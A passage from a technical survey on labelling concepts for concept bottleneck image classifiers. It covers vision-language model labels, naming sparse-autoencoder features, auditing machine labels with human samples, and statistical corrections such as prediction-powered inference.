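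The concepts can predict the class well despite being inaccurate if they carry extra information about it. Debole and colleagues call this leakage. To measure it, they sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. For each number $\ell$, they train one classifier on the first $\ell$ true concepts and another on the first $\ell$ predicted ones. If $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{pred}}$ are the resulting F1 scores, then

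$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_\ell \max\big(F_\ell^{\text{pred}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\, 0\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(1 - F_\ell^{\text{true}}\big)}.$$

A value of 0 means the predicted concepts are never more informative about the class than the true ones, while a value near 1 means even a few supposedly irrelevant concepts reveal the class.

On CelebA, leakage was 0.99 for Naïve and 0.92 for VLG-CBM, compared with 0.41 for the standard bottleneck. Naïve's leakage may be high because its prompt gave LLaVA-Phi3 the person's gender before it answered each question, so its answers about lipstick or neckties could reflect the gender instead of the face. On CUB, leakage was at most 0.02 for all the machine-labelled models. However, a model that predicts the class poorly also tends to have a low leakage score.

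A mathematical shortcut can make the concepts almost irrelevant. In Label-free CBM, one matrix $W_c$ turns the embedding $z$ into concept scores, and another, $W_f$, turns those into class scores. The result is

$$W_f W_c z = Wz,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier. With enough different concepts, $W_f$ can undo whatever $W_c$ does, so almost any set of phrases will work. Tapli and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet, where linear models reached over 85% accuracy with random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts. Terms from Roman law worked too.

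To fix this, they place a nonlinear step between two linear layers in the part of the network that predicts the concepts, so the matrices cannot merge. Class accuracy then depends more on the choice of concepts, but the training labels still come from a vision-language model and can be wrong.

### Agreement in newer models

CLIP and LLaVA-Phi3 are now old, and Debole and colleagues expected larger models to give better labels. Hrynenko and colleagues tested three newer but still small models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-4b and Llama-3.2-11B. They asked each model about 67 privacy-related attributes, such as tattoos, signatures and hair colour, in 8,000 photographs.

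The models detected most of the attributes that people had marked, but also labelled many as present that people had not marked. For most attributes and models, the average of recall on "present" and recall on "absent" was above 0.75, compared with 0.5 for always giving the same answer. Precision for "present" was much lower. Qwen did best, with a macro F1 above 0.6 for 55 of the 67 attributes. Gemma's macro F1 was between 0.4 and 0.6 for 57 attributes.

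Some of the apparent false alarms were attributes that the human annotators had missed. Each photograph had only one annotator, who checked about 7,000 photographs against a long list of attributes. Hrynenko and colleagues took the five attributes on which the models agreed most. For each attribute, two people re-examined 50 photographs that all three models had marked "present" and the original annotator had marked "absent".

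| Attribute | Models were right | Common model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spectators | 70% | groups of people not watching an event |
| Age group | 64% | animals, drawings, statues |
| Partly visible face | 40% | fully visible faces, animals |
| Hair colour | 22% | drawings, statues, animals |
| Gender | 18% | statues, drawings, dolls |

On average, the models were right in 43% of these cases. A model with a measured precision of 50% would have a true precision of about 71% if 43% of its apparent false alarms were correct. The sample covers only the attributes on which the models agreed most, so the correction could be quite different for other attributes.

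Many of the remaining errors come from definitions. The annotators counted only living people, but a statue of a woman can reasonably count as showing gender. A clearer prompt might fix this. The distinction between partly and fully visible faces caused a more systematic difference. The annotators marked only "fully visible" in 15% of photographs and only "partly visible" in 10%, while Qwen did so in 1% and 21%. An auditor using Qwen's labels would conclude that photographs with only partly visible faces were about twice as common as the annotators had found.

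Larger models are more consistent, but evidence of their accuracy is limited. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) compared three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with experts who rated housing in street-view photographs. Agreement within and between the models was above 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models' ratings had a correlation above 0.78 with the experts' ratings, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly further from the experts than the other models. The comparison with experts covered only 25 images and 300 ratings.

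These results are more relevant to current practice than those for CLIP, but they do not show how well the strongest available models label a typical set of concepts. A team with 300 seed images can test these models on its own concepts, and the result will be more useful than any published average.

### Medical images

General models are trained on fewer examples of specialist terms, so medical researchers have trained their own models. MONET (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) is a CLIP-style model for dermatology. Its developers trained it on 105,550 skin images paired with text from the medical literature, then scored images by their similarity to a concept's description. They reported that its concept labels were competitive with those of models trained on dermatologists' labels. This suggests that general models fail on medical concepts at least partly because of their training data.

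The later comparison in *Concepts Worth Having* shows the risk of using a general model instead. On skin lesions, the best baseline that used labels from a vision-language model did only slightly better than chance. However, the "concepts" in that test were diagnoses, which are harder to recognise than visible features such as scaling or crusting.

Expert labels are an imperfect standard here too. A model that correctly reported redness on dark skin would score lower against SkinCon's labels, which often omit it. A second group of dermatologists should therefore review a sample of the disagreements, as Hrynenko and colleagues' annotators did.

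### Concepts that go wrong

CLIP has difficulty with small parts because it represents a whole photograph by one embedding. A flashing light on a distant ambulance has little influence on that embedding. Benou and Riklin Raviv work around this by drawing a red circle around one part of the image at a time and recalculating the similarity. The circle makes CLIP's score depend more on that region while keeping the surroundings in view. This takes more computation, since a 7 × 7 grid needs 49 embeddings per image instead of one.

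CLIP can also attach a property to the wrong object. In Debole and colleagues' tests on Shapes3d, the CLIP-based models' scores for "green object" also changed with the colour of the floor and the wall. Similarly, a white cross on a red ambulance could get a high score for "red cross". A yes-or-no question about a cropped box is a better test of such concepts than a similarity score for the whole photograph.

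Vision-language models also handle negation poorly. On CelebA, "no beard" was among the concepts that the CLIP-based models confused most with others. The phrase contains the word "beard", so its embedding may be close to those of photographs of bearded men. Labelling "beard" and reversing the answer is safer.

Counts cause similar trouble because "two lights" and "three lights" are nearly the same phrase and can describe nearly identical photographs. Counting a detector's boxes is more direct, although overlapping boxes and missed lights still cause errors. Relative terms such as "slightly big", one of the Shapes3d concepts, have no clear meaning without examples, which seed images can supply.

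### Machine labels or human ones

Machine labels are much cheaper than human labels. People who spent 8 seconds per image plus 1.2 seconds per concept would need about 24,600 hours to check a million images for 67 concepts, which would cost about $370,000 at $15 an hour. If a model cost a hundredth of a cent per question, the same labels would cost $6,700. CLIP would be cheaper still. A team can also add a concept later without having people look at the images again.

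Unlike an annotator with 7,000 photographs to label, a vision-language model does not get tired and can apply the same definition to every image. Majority voting among three workers corrects many careless mistakes, but it does little when three models all make the same error, such as counting statues as people.

Machine labels suit common, clearly visible concepts that have passed a test on the seed images. Human labels are worth collecting for rare, subtle or specialist concepts, and for deciding what a concept means in doubtful cases. A team can also use both. Debole and colleagues attribute VH-CBM's advantage over vision-language labels to the embeddings, which capture the overall structure of a dataset better than CLIP's scores describe individual images. If CLIP's score for "flashing light" fails the test, a linear probe trained on the same embeddings and the seed labels may still work.

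## Naming a model's internal features once instead of labelling images

All the methods so far label images one at a time, whether by a person or a machine. But a classifier already computes thousands of numbers for every image it processes, and some of them correspond to recognisable things. If one of these numbers is high whenever a photograph shows a flashing light, it can serve as the score for "flashing light" on any new photograph without further labelling. Naming the numbers is also less work than labelling every image, since a network has only a few thousand of them and a collection may hold millions of images. For this reason, Bianchi and colleagues suggested labelling a network's filters once.

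The saving depends on a single name fitting everything a feature responds to, and early work already gave reasons for doubt.

### Units, activation maps and patches

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named a network's units automatically by comparing them with labels that people had already made. Their image collection, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. The positions above the threshold form a region $M_k(x)$ in image $x$, which they compared with the region $L_c(x)$ labelled as concept $c$:

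$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest value, provided that value is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8% of their area.

Crowd workers then judged whether a name described most of the patches in 15 images that activated the unit strongly. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Both the naming and the test used only the strongest activations. The method also cannot name anything missing from Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues later found that about half of the units they tested got very different names when a different dataset was used.

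In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let people decide whether a feature should have one name or several. They compressed a bird classifier's 4,096 internal features into five for each of 12 species, and mapped the image region responsible for each important activation. Five annotators sorted about 1,500 of these maps, with different features mixed together, into named groups.

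For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, often because the map highlighted background or the edge of the picture. Of the maps they named, only about half belonged to the most common group for their feature, so using one name per feature would have been wrong for about half of them. Some of this is probably due to reducing thousands of features to five. It isn't due to disagreement between annotators, because each figure comes from one annotator's own groups.

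In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) named groups of image patches instead. Their method, ACE, which Balayn and colleagues compared with SECA, cuts 50 images of a class into patches at three sizes, runs each patch through a network and clusters patches with similar activations. Patches from a new image go to the nearest cluster, so someone can name a cluster once and use that name to label any number of images.

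People found the clusters coherent but did not always agree on a name. When 30 participants described clusters in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. The two most common words covered 77%, and some answers differed only in granularity, such as "person" and "face".

*Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (Jain, 2023) uses ACE's clusters to label every training image. It draws a sphere around each cluster, just large enough to include the cluster's most distant patch, and assigns the concept to an image if any of the image's patches falls inside. One stray patch can therefore enlarge the sphere and produce many false labels. The method also checks an image only against clusters from its own class, so the labels partly reveal the class. On bird photographs, the resulting classifier was less accurate than an ordinary one, and Jain suspects that clusters of forest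 and sea caused this.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes any single name wrong. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a classifier's activations $a$ as a longer list of numbers $h$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a-b) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b.$$

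ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training chooses the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term preserves the information from the activations. The second penalises the sum of the entries in $h$, so the autoencoder has to describe each image with few entries. Each entry is a feature. A photograph of an ambulance at night might activate one feature for flashing lights, another for wheels, and a few dozen others.

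In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, the autoencoder for ImageNet turned 2,048 activations into 8,192 features, of which about 39 were active in an average image. The training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. A feature therefore need not match a human concept, and someone still has to find out what each one responds to.

### From features to concept labels

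The pipeline in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, called M-CBM, starts with an existing classifier and has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, and drop features that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a multimodal model, ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. GPT-4.1 writes a short name, and software merges near-identical names.
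3. Have GPT-4.1 judge whether the concept is present in up to 1,000 images, shown in grids of 25 beside a reference grid of the feature's 25 strongest images.
4. Train a linear concept layer to predict these labels from the original classifier's activations, skipping every image–concept pair without a label.
5. Train a second linear layer, with most of its weights at zero, to predict the class from the concepts.

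M-CBM uses the autoencoder's features to supply the concept vocabulary and to help find images worth labelling. The final concept scores come from a layer trained on explicit labels. Using the features themselves as scores would avoid the labelling, but a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

Naming costs about 2 cents per concept, and labelling costs about 14 cents. For ImageNet's 2,648 concepts, labelling cost $370 and covered less than 0.1% of the 3.4 billion image–concept pairs. At the same rate, labelling every pair would cost about $470,000, or about $12 million with one image per prompt. The paper calls exhaustive labelling computationally infeasible. A detector has the same problem, since running Grounding DINO on every ImageNet image for every concept would take about 300 GPU-days. Using a model instead of people makes each label cheaper, but labelling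 a large dataset for thousands of concepts can still exceed the budget.

The table compares M-CBM with other bottleneck models when about five concepts account for 95% of a class's score. This version of VLG-CBM checks each image for every concept, not only those listed for its class.

| Class accuracy | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
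| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.12% | 64.55% | too expensive |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |

M-CBM scores 3 to 7 percentage points lower than the original classifier, which is a good result for such short explanations. Its concept predictions had average AUCs of 0.90 on birds, 0.81 on skin lesions and 0.89 on ImageNet, though these measure agreement with GPT-4.1's labels rather than human labels.

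The choice of images may also inflate the AUCs. Half of the images chosen for labelling activate the feature, and for a common feature these come from the strongest 5%. The other half do not activate it. The many weakly activating images, which are probably the hardest to judge, get no labels for that concept unless the feature is rare. If the test images were chosen the same way, the AUC on a random sample would probably be lower. Setting thresholds requires a separate random sample, as it does with hand-picked seeds.

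The results depend heavily on the model that writes the names and labels. With InternVL3.5, an open model, the ImageNet AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.71 and class accuracy from 72.18% to 56.76%. Its names were more generic, and merging left only 1,768 concepts. GPT-4.1 also gave some features of harmless moles questionable names about skin tone, perhaps because the highlighting covered the skin around the mole.

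The reference grid helps GPT-4.1 interpret a vague name. On CUB, it raised agreement with human labels from 65.91% to 69.46%. The grid could also cause labelling errors if its 25 images shared something other than the named concept. To test this, the researchers replaced five reference images with images of an unrelated concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of images showing the unrelated concept, compared with 19.8% of other negatives. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 293 of the test images showed the unrelated concept, so an increase of up to about 8 percentage points remains possible.

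### Naming only the features a task needs

M-CBM names its features before finding out which of them matter for the classes. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, reverse the order. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and build a small concept-based student that imitates it. Each round finds the images on which the two differ most, and the regions that influence the teacher but not the student. Features active in those regions become candidates, and each gets the score

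$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert_2}{\lVert c_j \rVert_2},$$

where $c_j$ lists feature $j$'s activation in every image and $R$ is the part of the teacher's output that the selected features do not yet explain. The student gains the feature with the highest score. In one run, for example, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer features than a linear classifier that used all the active features. It needed 145 on average and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Choosing features at random also did well, with 231 features and a gap of 2.1 points, so much of the reduction comes from the tasks needing few features. On the sixth dataset, which covers skin lesions, AnyBottle needed about half of the active features.

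With so few features, a team can name each one carefully. Stammer and colleagues name features with MAIA, an AI agent that generates and edits images to test what a feature responds to. They recommend that a person check the names, and they leave a systematic test of them to future work. Their measure of concept quality is how similar the images that most activate a feature are to each other, so it cannot detect a name that fails on other images.

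### Names that fit only the strongest images

Suppose the ten images that activate a feature most strongly all show ambulances with flashing lights at night. "Flashing light" is a natural name, but the feature might respond to any bright blue spot, and it might activate more weakly on neon signs and police uniforms. Using the feature as a score for "flashing light" would then mislabel many ordinary photographs.

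Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how well names predict activations. For 1,000 autoencoder features per benchmark, they showed GPT-5.6-Terra pairs of similar images and asked which one activated the feature strongly. With a description written from the feature's strongest images, the model picked the right image 59% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Showing it the strongest images themselves gave 61% to 75%. Adding images with low activations raised this to 68% to 77%, which is a reason to look at both kinds of image when naming a feature. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so a name would probably do better on random pairs.

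Highlighting the active region isn't enough to establish what a feature means either, because each patch's representation in a vision transformer also contains information from the rest of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "roaring face" feature that depends on eyes and a nose appearing together, not just on an open mouth. A person who saw only the highlighted patch could easily choose the wrong name.

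### Checking a name on the whole dataset

The direct way to test a feature's name is to have people check every image for the named concept and compare their labels with the feature's activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025, later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that this costs about $600 per name, with three raters for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

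Their measure is the correlation $\rho$ between activation and concept, which is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ over all images. Here $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ are image $i$'s activation and concept label after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Most images have neither a strong activation nor the concept, so raters would spend most of their time on images that contribute almost nothing to $\rho$.

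Importance sampling shows raters the influential images more often, then gives those images less weight to compensate. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 photographs, and 80 of those 100 show a flashing light. An auditor wants to estimate the share of all photographs that activate the feature and show a flashing light, which is 0.8%. A random sample of 20 photographs has an 82% chance of including none that activate the feature.

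The auditor can instead give each draw a 50% chance of coming from the 100 active photographs. Each of these is now 50 times as likely to come up, so each counts for 1/50. If ten of the 20 draws are active and eight of those show a light, the estimate is

$$\frac{8 \times \tfrac{1}{50}}{20} = 0.8\%.$$

The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2 points for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need about 80 times as many photographs to be as precise.

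The correlation also depends on how many of the 9,900 photographs that do not activate the feature show a light. If none do, the correlation is 0.89. If 1% do, it falls to 0.59. Someone who checked only the active photographs could not tell these cases apart, because those photographs are the same in both. Even in the second case, ten photographs drawn at random from the other 9,900 would include no light about 90% of the time.

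Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use a cheap guess about the concept as well. SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, provides a standardised guess $\hat c_i$ for each image, and the chance of drawing the image is

$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i \hat c_i + \epsilon|,$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ (0.001) is meant to keep every image in play. An inactive photograph that SigLIP thinks contains a light now has a much better chance of selection than an ordinary inactive one. With $p_i$ as the chance under random sampling, the weight $p_i/q_i$ corrects for the unequal chances. SigLIP's mistakes make the estimate less precise but, with the right weights, do not bias it towards SigLIP's answers.

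### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". At that error rate, if 1% of images contain a concept, only about 6% of a single rater's "present" labels would be correct.

Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability $\pi$ that the concept is present. If $k$ of $m$ raters say "present" and each errs independently with probability $\eta$, then

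$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

Two "present" answers raise the probability to only 31% if the prior is 1%, but to 98% if the prior is 50%. SigLIP supplies a separate prior for each image, so less agreement among raters is needed where the concept was already likely.

The 2025 preprint estimates that importance sampling cuts the number of labels about 30-fold and that the Bayesian method cuts it about another fivefold. The revised *Beyond Top Activations* lowers these estimates to about 15-fold and threefold. Checking a name with 90 images and two raters cost 72 cents, so the full study of 1,000 combinations of neuron and name cost $720. Without the two techniques, it would have cost $108,000 by the preprint's estimate, or about $32,000 by the revised factors. At 72 cents each, checking all of M-CBM's 2,648 ImageNet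 names would cost about $1,900, which many projects could afford.

Like majority voting, the Bayesian method cannot correct a mistake that raters share. Its prior comes from SigLIP, so SigLIP's predictions also somewhat influence the final labels. This gives an advantage to Linear Explanations, the best naming method in the study, because it also used SigLIP to choose names. Linear Explanations still came first when every image had the same prior, so the ranking does not depend on that advantage, but its average correlation on one network fell from 0.24 to 0.15.

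Even the best names described the neurons poorly. Across both networks and both priors, the average correlation was 0.19 for Linear Explanations and only 0.12 for MAIA, the agent that AnyBottle uses. Oikarinen and colleagues think the names from language-model methods were often too specific because they described only the strongest images. These were ordinary neurons, and the researchers expect such methods to do better on autoencoder features, which should mix fewer concepts. Remaining errors in the human labels may also have lowered the scores. But a correlation of 0.2 is far too low to use a neuron's activation as a propagated label without checking it first.

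### Concepts without a feature

A team that names features is limited to the concepts those features represent. An auditor who wants to know about red crosses may find a feature for emergency-vehicle markings in general, or none at all. Stammer and colleagues note that their method cannot select a concept that is missing from the autoencoder's features, even if the teacher relies on it. A missing feature is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores the concept, because the autoencoder may have split the concept among several features or lost it in the reconstruction.

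The vocabulary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting point. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared vision autoencoders that differed only in this respect and found that about 29% of features had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in another run. A team that retrains its autoencoder may therefore have to name most of the features again, and may lose the one it was using for "flashing light".

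A team can instead start from the user's concept by running its 300 labelled seed images through the autoencoder and finding the feature whose activations best match the human labels for "red cross". With thousands of features, one may match by chance, so the team should test the best match on labelled images it did not use in the search. If no feature passes, the team can still look for the concept by training a linear probe on the classifier's full activations, since a probe can combine information from many features.

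## Checking machine labels and correcting dataset-level scores

Named features, linear probes and vision-language models can all label a million images, but all will mislabel some. A few hundred new human labels are enough to estimate how often they do so for a common concept. These human labels can also correct a dataset-level score, but they cannot show which of the unchecked machine labels are wrong.

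### Drawing the audit sample

The images in an audit must not have been used to train the labelling method or set its thresholds, because a probe that has memorised its seed images makes no mistakes on them, however many it makes on other images. People labelling the audit sample should not see the propagated labels, the class or the classifier's prediction, because any of these could influence their judgement.

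Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of a yes-or-no labelling method. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of absent concepts that the method correctly marks "absent". An auditor needs both for every concept, because a good average over 100 concepts can hide one that the method never detects. If the explanation compares classes, the auditor also needs both for every class.

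This uses up a sample quickly. Suppose a concept occurs in 30% of ambulances and 10% of vans, and people label 150 of each. Only about 45 ambulances and 15 vans will show the concept. If the method finds 80% of them, the margin of error for its sensitivity is about 12 percentage points for ambulances and 20 for vans. Even if the method finds the concept in all 15 vans, its true sensitivity could still be only 82%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which is about automatic scoring of language models, therefore treats an observed sensitivity of 100% as an uncertain estimate.

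For rare concepts, people should check more of the images that the method has flagged and weight the results, as in importance sampling. Here is an example with 100,000 images:

| | Flagged "present" | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the collection | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Images people check | 200 | 400 |
| Concept present, according to people | 100 | 1 |
| Weight of each checked image | 10 | 245 |
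| Estimated images with the concept | 1,000 | 245 |

The estimated sensitivity is 1,000 out of 1,245, or 80%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 100 out of 101, or 99%. A random sample of 600 images would have contained only about seven with the concept.

Precision is well measured, at about 50%, but sensitivity is not. The estimate of 245 missed images is based on a single photograph, and its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 1,360, so sensitivity could be from 42% to 99%. Checking extra images with scores just below the threshold helps if most of the misses are there. Ruling out misses among the images with the lowest scores takes thousands of human labels.

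### How errors weaken or create an association

For two classes of equal size, with concept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average share $\bar p$, Cramér's V (SECA's typicality score) is

$$V = \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{2\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}}.$$

With true shares of 30% and 10%, V is 0.25. Now suppose a labelling method has a sensitivity $q_1$ of 80% and a specificity $q_0$ of 90%, so that it wrongly flags 10% of the images without the concept. It will report the concept in a share

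$$p' = q_1\,p + (1-q_0)(1-p)$$

of each class, which is 31% of ambulances and 17% of vans. V falls to 0.16. An auditor who uses a cut-off of 0.2 would discard a concept that is three times as common in one class as in the other, and labelling more images would not help.

The difference between the classes has shrunk from 20 points to 14 because equal error rates multiply it by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, here 0.7. This quantity, Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that guesses. Solving the equation for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

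$$p = \frac{p' + q_0 - 1}{J}.$$

It recovers the true shares of 30% and 10%, and with them the V of 0.25.

Error rates that differ between classes can create an apparent association where none exists. In the next example, 20% of the images in each class show a flashing light, but the method partly recognises ambulances instead of lights. It therefore detects a larger share of the real lights in ambulance images, and also more often labels a light where there is none.

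| | Ambulances | Vans | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share with a light | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | |
| Share of negatives wrongly flagged | 25% | 5% | |
| Share with the propagated label | 38% | 18% | 0.22 |
| Corrected with average error rates | 35% | 5% | 0.38 |
| Corrected with each class's own error rates | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The false association passes the cut-off. Correcting it with error rates averaged over both classes makes it much stronger, so a careless correction can be worse than leaving the score uncorrected.

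*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem when one language model grades the answers of two others. On a set of biology questions, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each group and checking whether the values differ, but warns that similar values are not sufficient. In the ambulance example, J is 0.65 for both classes, so this check would miss the problem, but comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal it.

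Even the right correction can be too imprecise to use. Dividing by J magnifies random error, and for one of Fiedler's models J was only 0.09, with an interval that included zero. *Validating the Comparison* corrected two experimental conditions separately, and the interval for the difference between them ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so the effect could be in either direction.

### Prediction-powered inference

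There is usually a better way to use the same human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average propagated label over the whole collection and add the average difference between human and propagated labels in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the propagated label (1 or 0), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of images without human labels and $n$ is the number with them. Survey statisticians have long called this formula for averages the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

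Suppose the method flags 24% of 49,000 images. In a random sample of 300, people mark the concept in 66 (22%) and the method flags 78 (26%). The method overcounts by 4 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 24% − 4% = 20%. The human labels alone would have given 22%. The method flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many positives, and the formula adjusts for this.

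The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

With $N$ at 49,000, the second term is small, so the margin depends mostly on $\sigma^2_{y-f}$, the variance of the difference between the human labels and the method's labels. At a true base rate of 20%, a method with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity disagrees with people on 12% of images, and this variance is 0.118. The variance of the human labels is 0.16, so the margin falls only from 4.5 points to 3.9. With 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it falls to 1.9 points.

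Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived formulas for comparing this approach with the Rogan–Gladen correction. For 300 human labels and 49,000 other images, each estimate is as precise as the following number of human labels would be alone:

| Estimate | 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
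| Human labels only | 300 | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 220 | 1,590 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 400 | 1,780 |
| Tuned version | 520 | 1,890 |

With the weaker method, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate that ignores the propagated labels. Prediction-powered inference saves labelling 100 images, or about 14 hours of work at SECA's rate. With the better method, whose labels are nearly all correct, it saves labelling about 1,480 images, or 207 hours of work.

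The tuned version, from *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the propagated labels by a number $\lambda$ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original estimate, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. The best value for the weaker method is about 0.61. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning, which is that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human and propagated labels. The reduction is about 43% for the weaker method and 85% for the better one.

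Prediction-powered inference needs tuning when a concept is rare. If a flashing light appears in 1% of images, a labelling method might find 90% of the lights but wrongly flag 10% of the other images. Without tuning, the false alarms vary so much between samples that the estimate from 300 human labels is only as precise as one from about 33 human labels alone. Tuning raises this equivalent to about 320, so the propagated labels add almost nothing. Even with tuning, the usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable because only about three of the 300 labels are positive.

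An auditor can correct an association by applying the method to each class separately and calculating V from the corrected shares. In the example with true shares of 30% and 10%, the raw labels for 49,000 images give a difference of 14 points with a margin of 0.7 points, which is too narrow to include the true difference of 20 points. With 150 human labels per class, the corrected difference is centred on the true value, with a margin of 7.8 points, or 6.6 with tuning. Human labels alone would give a margin of 8.8 points. Resampling the images many times and recalculating V each time gives an interval for V.

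### Random samples and fresh labels

The correction is valid for any labelling method, however poor, but only if the human-labelled images are a random sample of the collection. On hand-picked images, the method will probably make fewer mistakes than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that no statistical test of the data can fully confirm this assumption. The team has to justify it by how they drew the sample.

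The labelling method must also not have learned from the human labels used to estimate the correction. Song and colleagues call a violation "double-dipping". In the extreme case, a probe reproduces all 300 of its seed labels, so the estimated correction is zero. If the probe flags 24% of the collection when the true share is 20%, the auditor would report 24% with a margin of 0.4 percentage points.

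A team with only one set of 300 labels can still avoid this by dividing the labelled data into parts, as Zrnic and Candès (2023) do in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. With ten parts, each probe trains on 270 seeds and labels the other 30, so every seed gets a label from a probe that did not train on it. The correction comes from those labels, and the estimate for the other images comes from averaging the ten probes' labels. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more powerful than setting aside some of the labels for training alone.

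The sample can also deliberately favour some images, provided the team knows each image's chance of selection, $\pi(x)$. Each labelled image's correction is then weighted by $1/\pi(x)$. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this approach to prioritise human labelling of the images the model is least certain about, while keeping the confidence intervals valid. The gain depends on good uncertainty scores, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor ones can make the estimates noisier and the intervals wider. If the model is confidently wrong about an image, that image is unlikely to be selected, but its error gets a large weight if it is.

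Labels from ordinary active learning are unsuitable for this. VH-CBM, for example, never selects the pairs it is most confident about, and weighting the selected pairs cannot correct for their absence.

All these methods correct propagated labels towards what people would say, so they don't remove mistakes that people make consistently, such as overlooking redness on dark skin.

### Conformal guarantees

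Conformal methods use a set of calibration images to choose a threshold, then guarantee that some measure of error will stay below a chosen level on average. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply this to concept labels from Grounding DINO, which searches each image for the concepts that GPT-3 listed for its class. The method keeps each concept whose box has a confidence of at least $1-\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps more concepts. It then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average loss on $N$ calibration images is at most

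$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N}.$$

If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, as they are when both are drawn at random from the same collection, the expected loss on the new images is at most $\alpha$. This bound requires no assumption about how the detector works.

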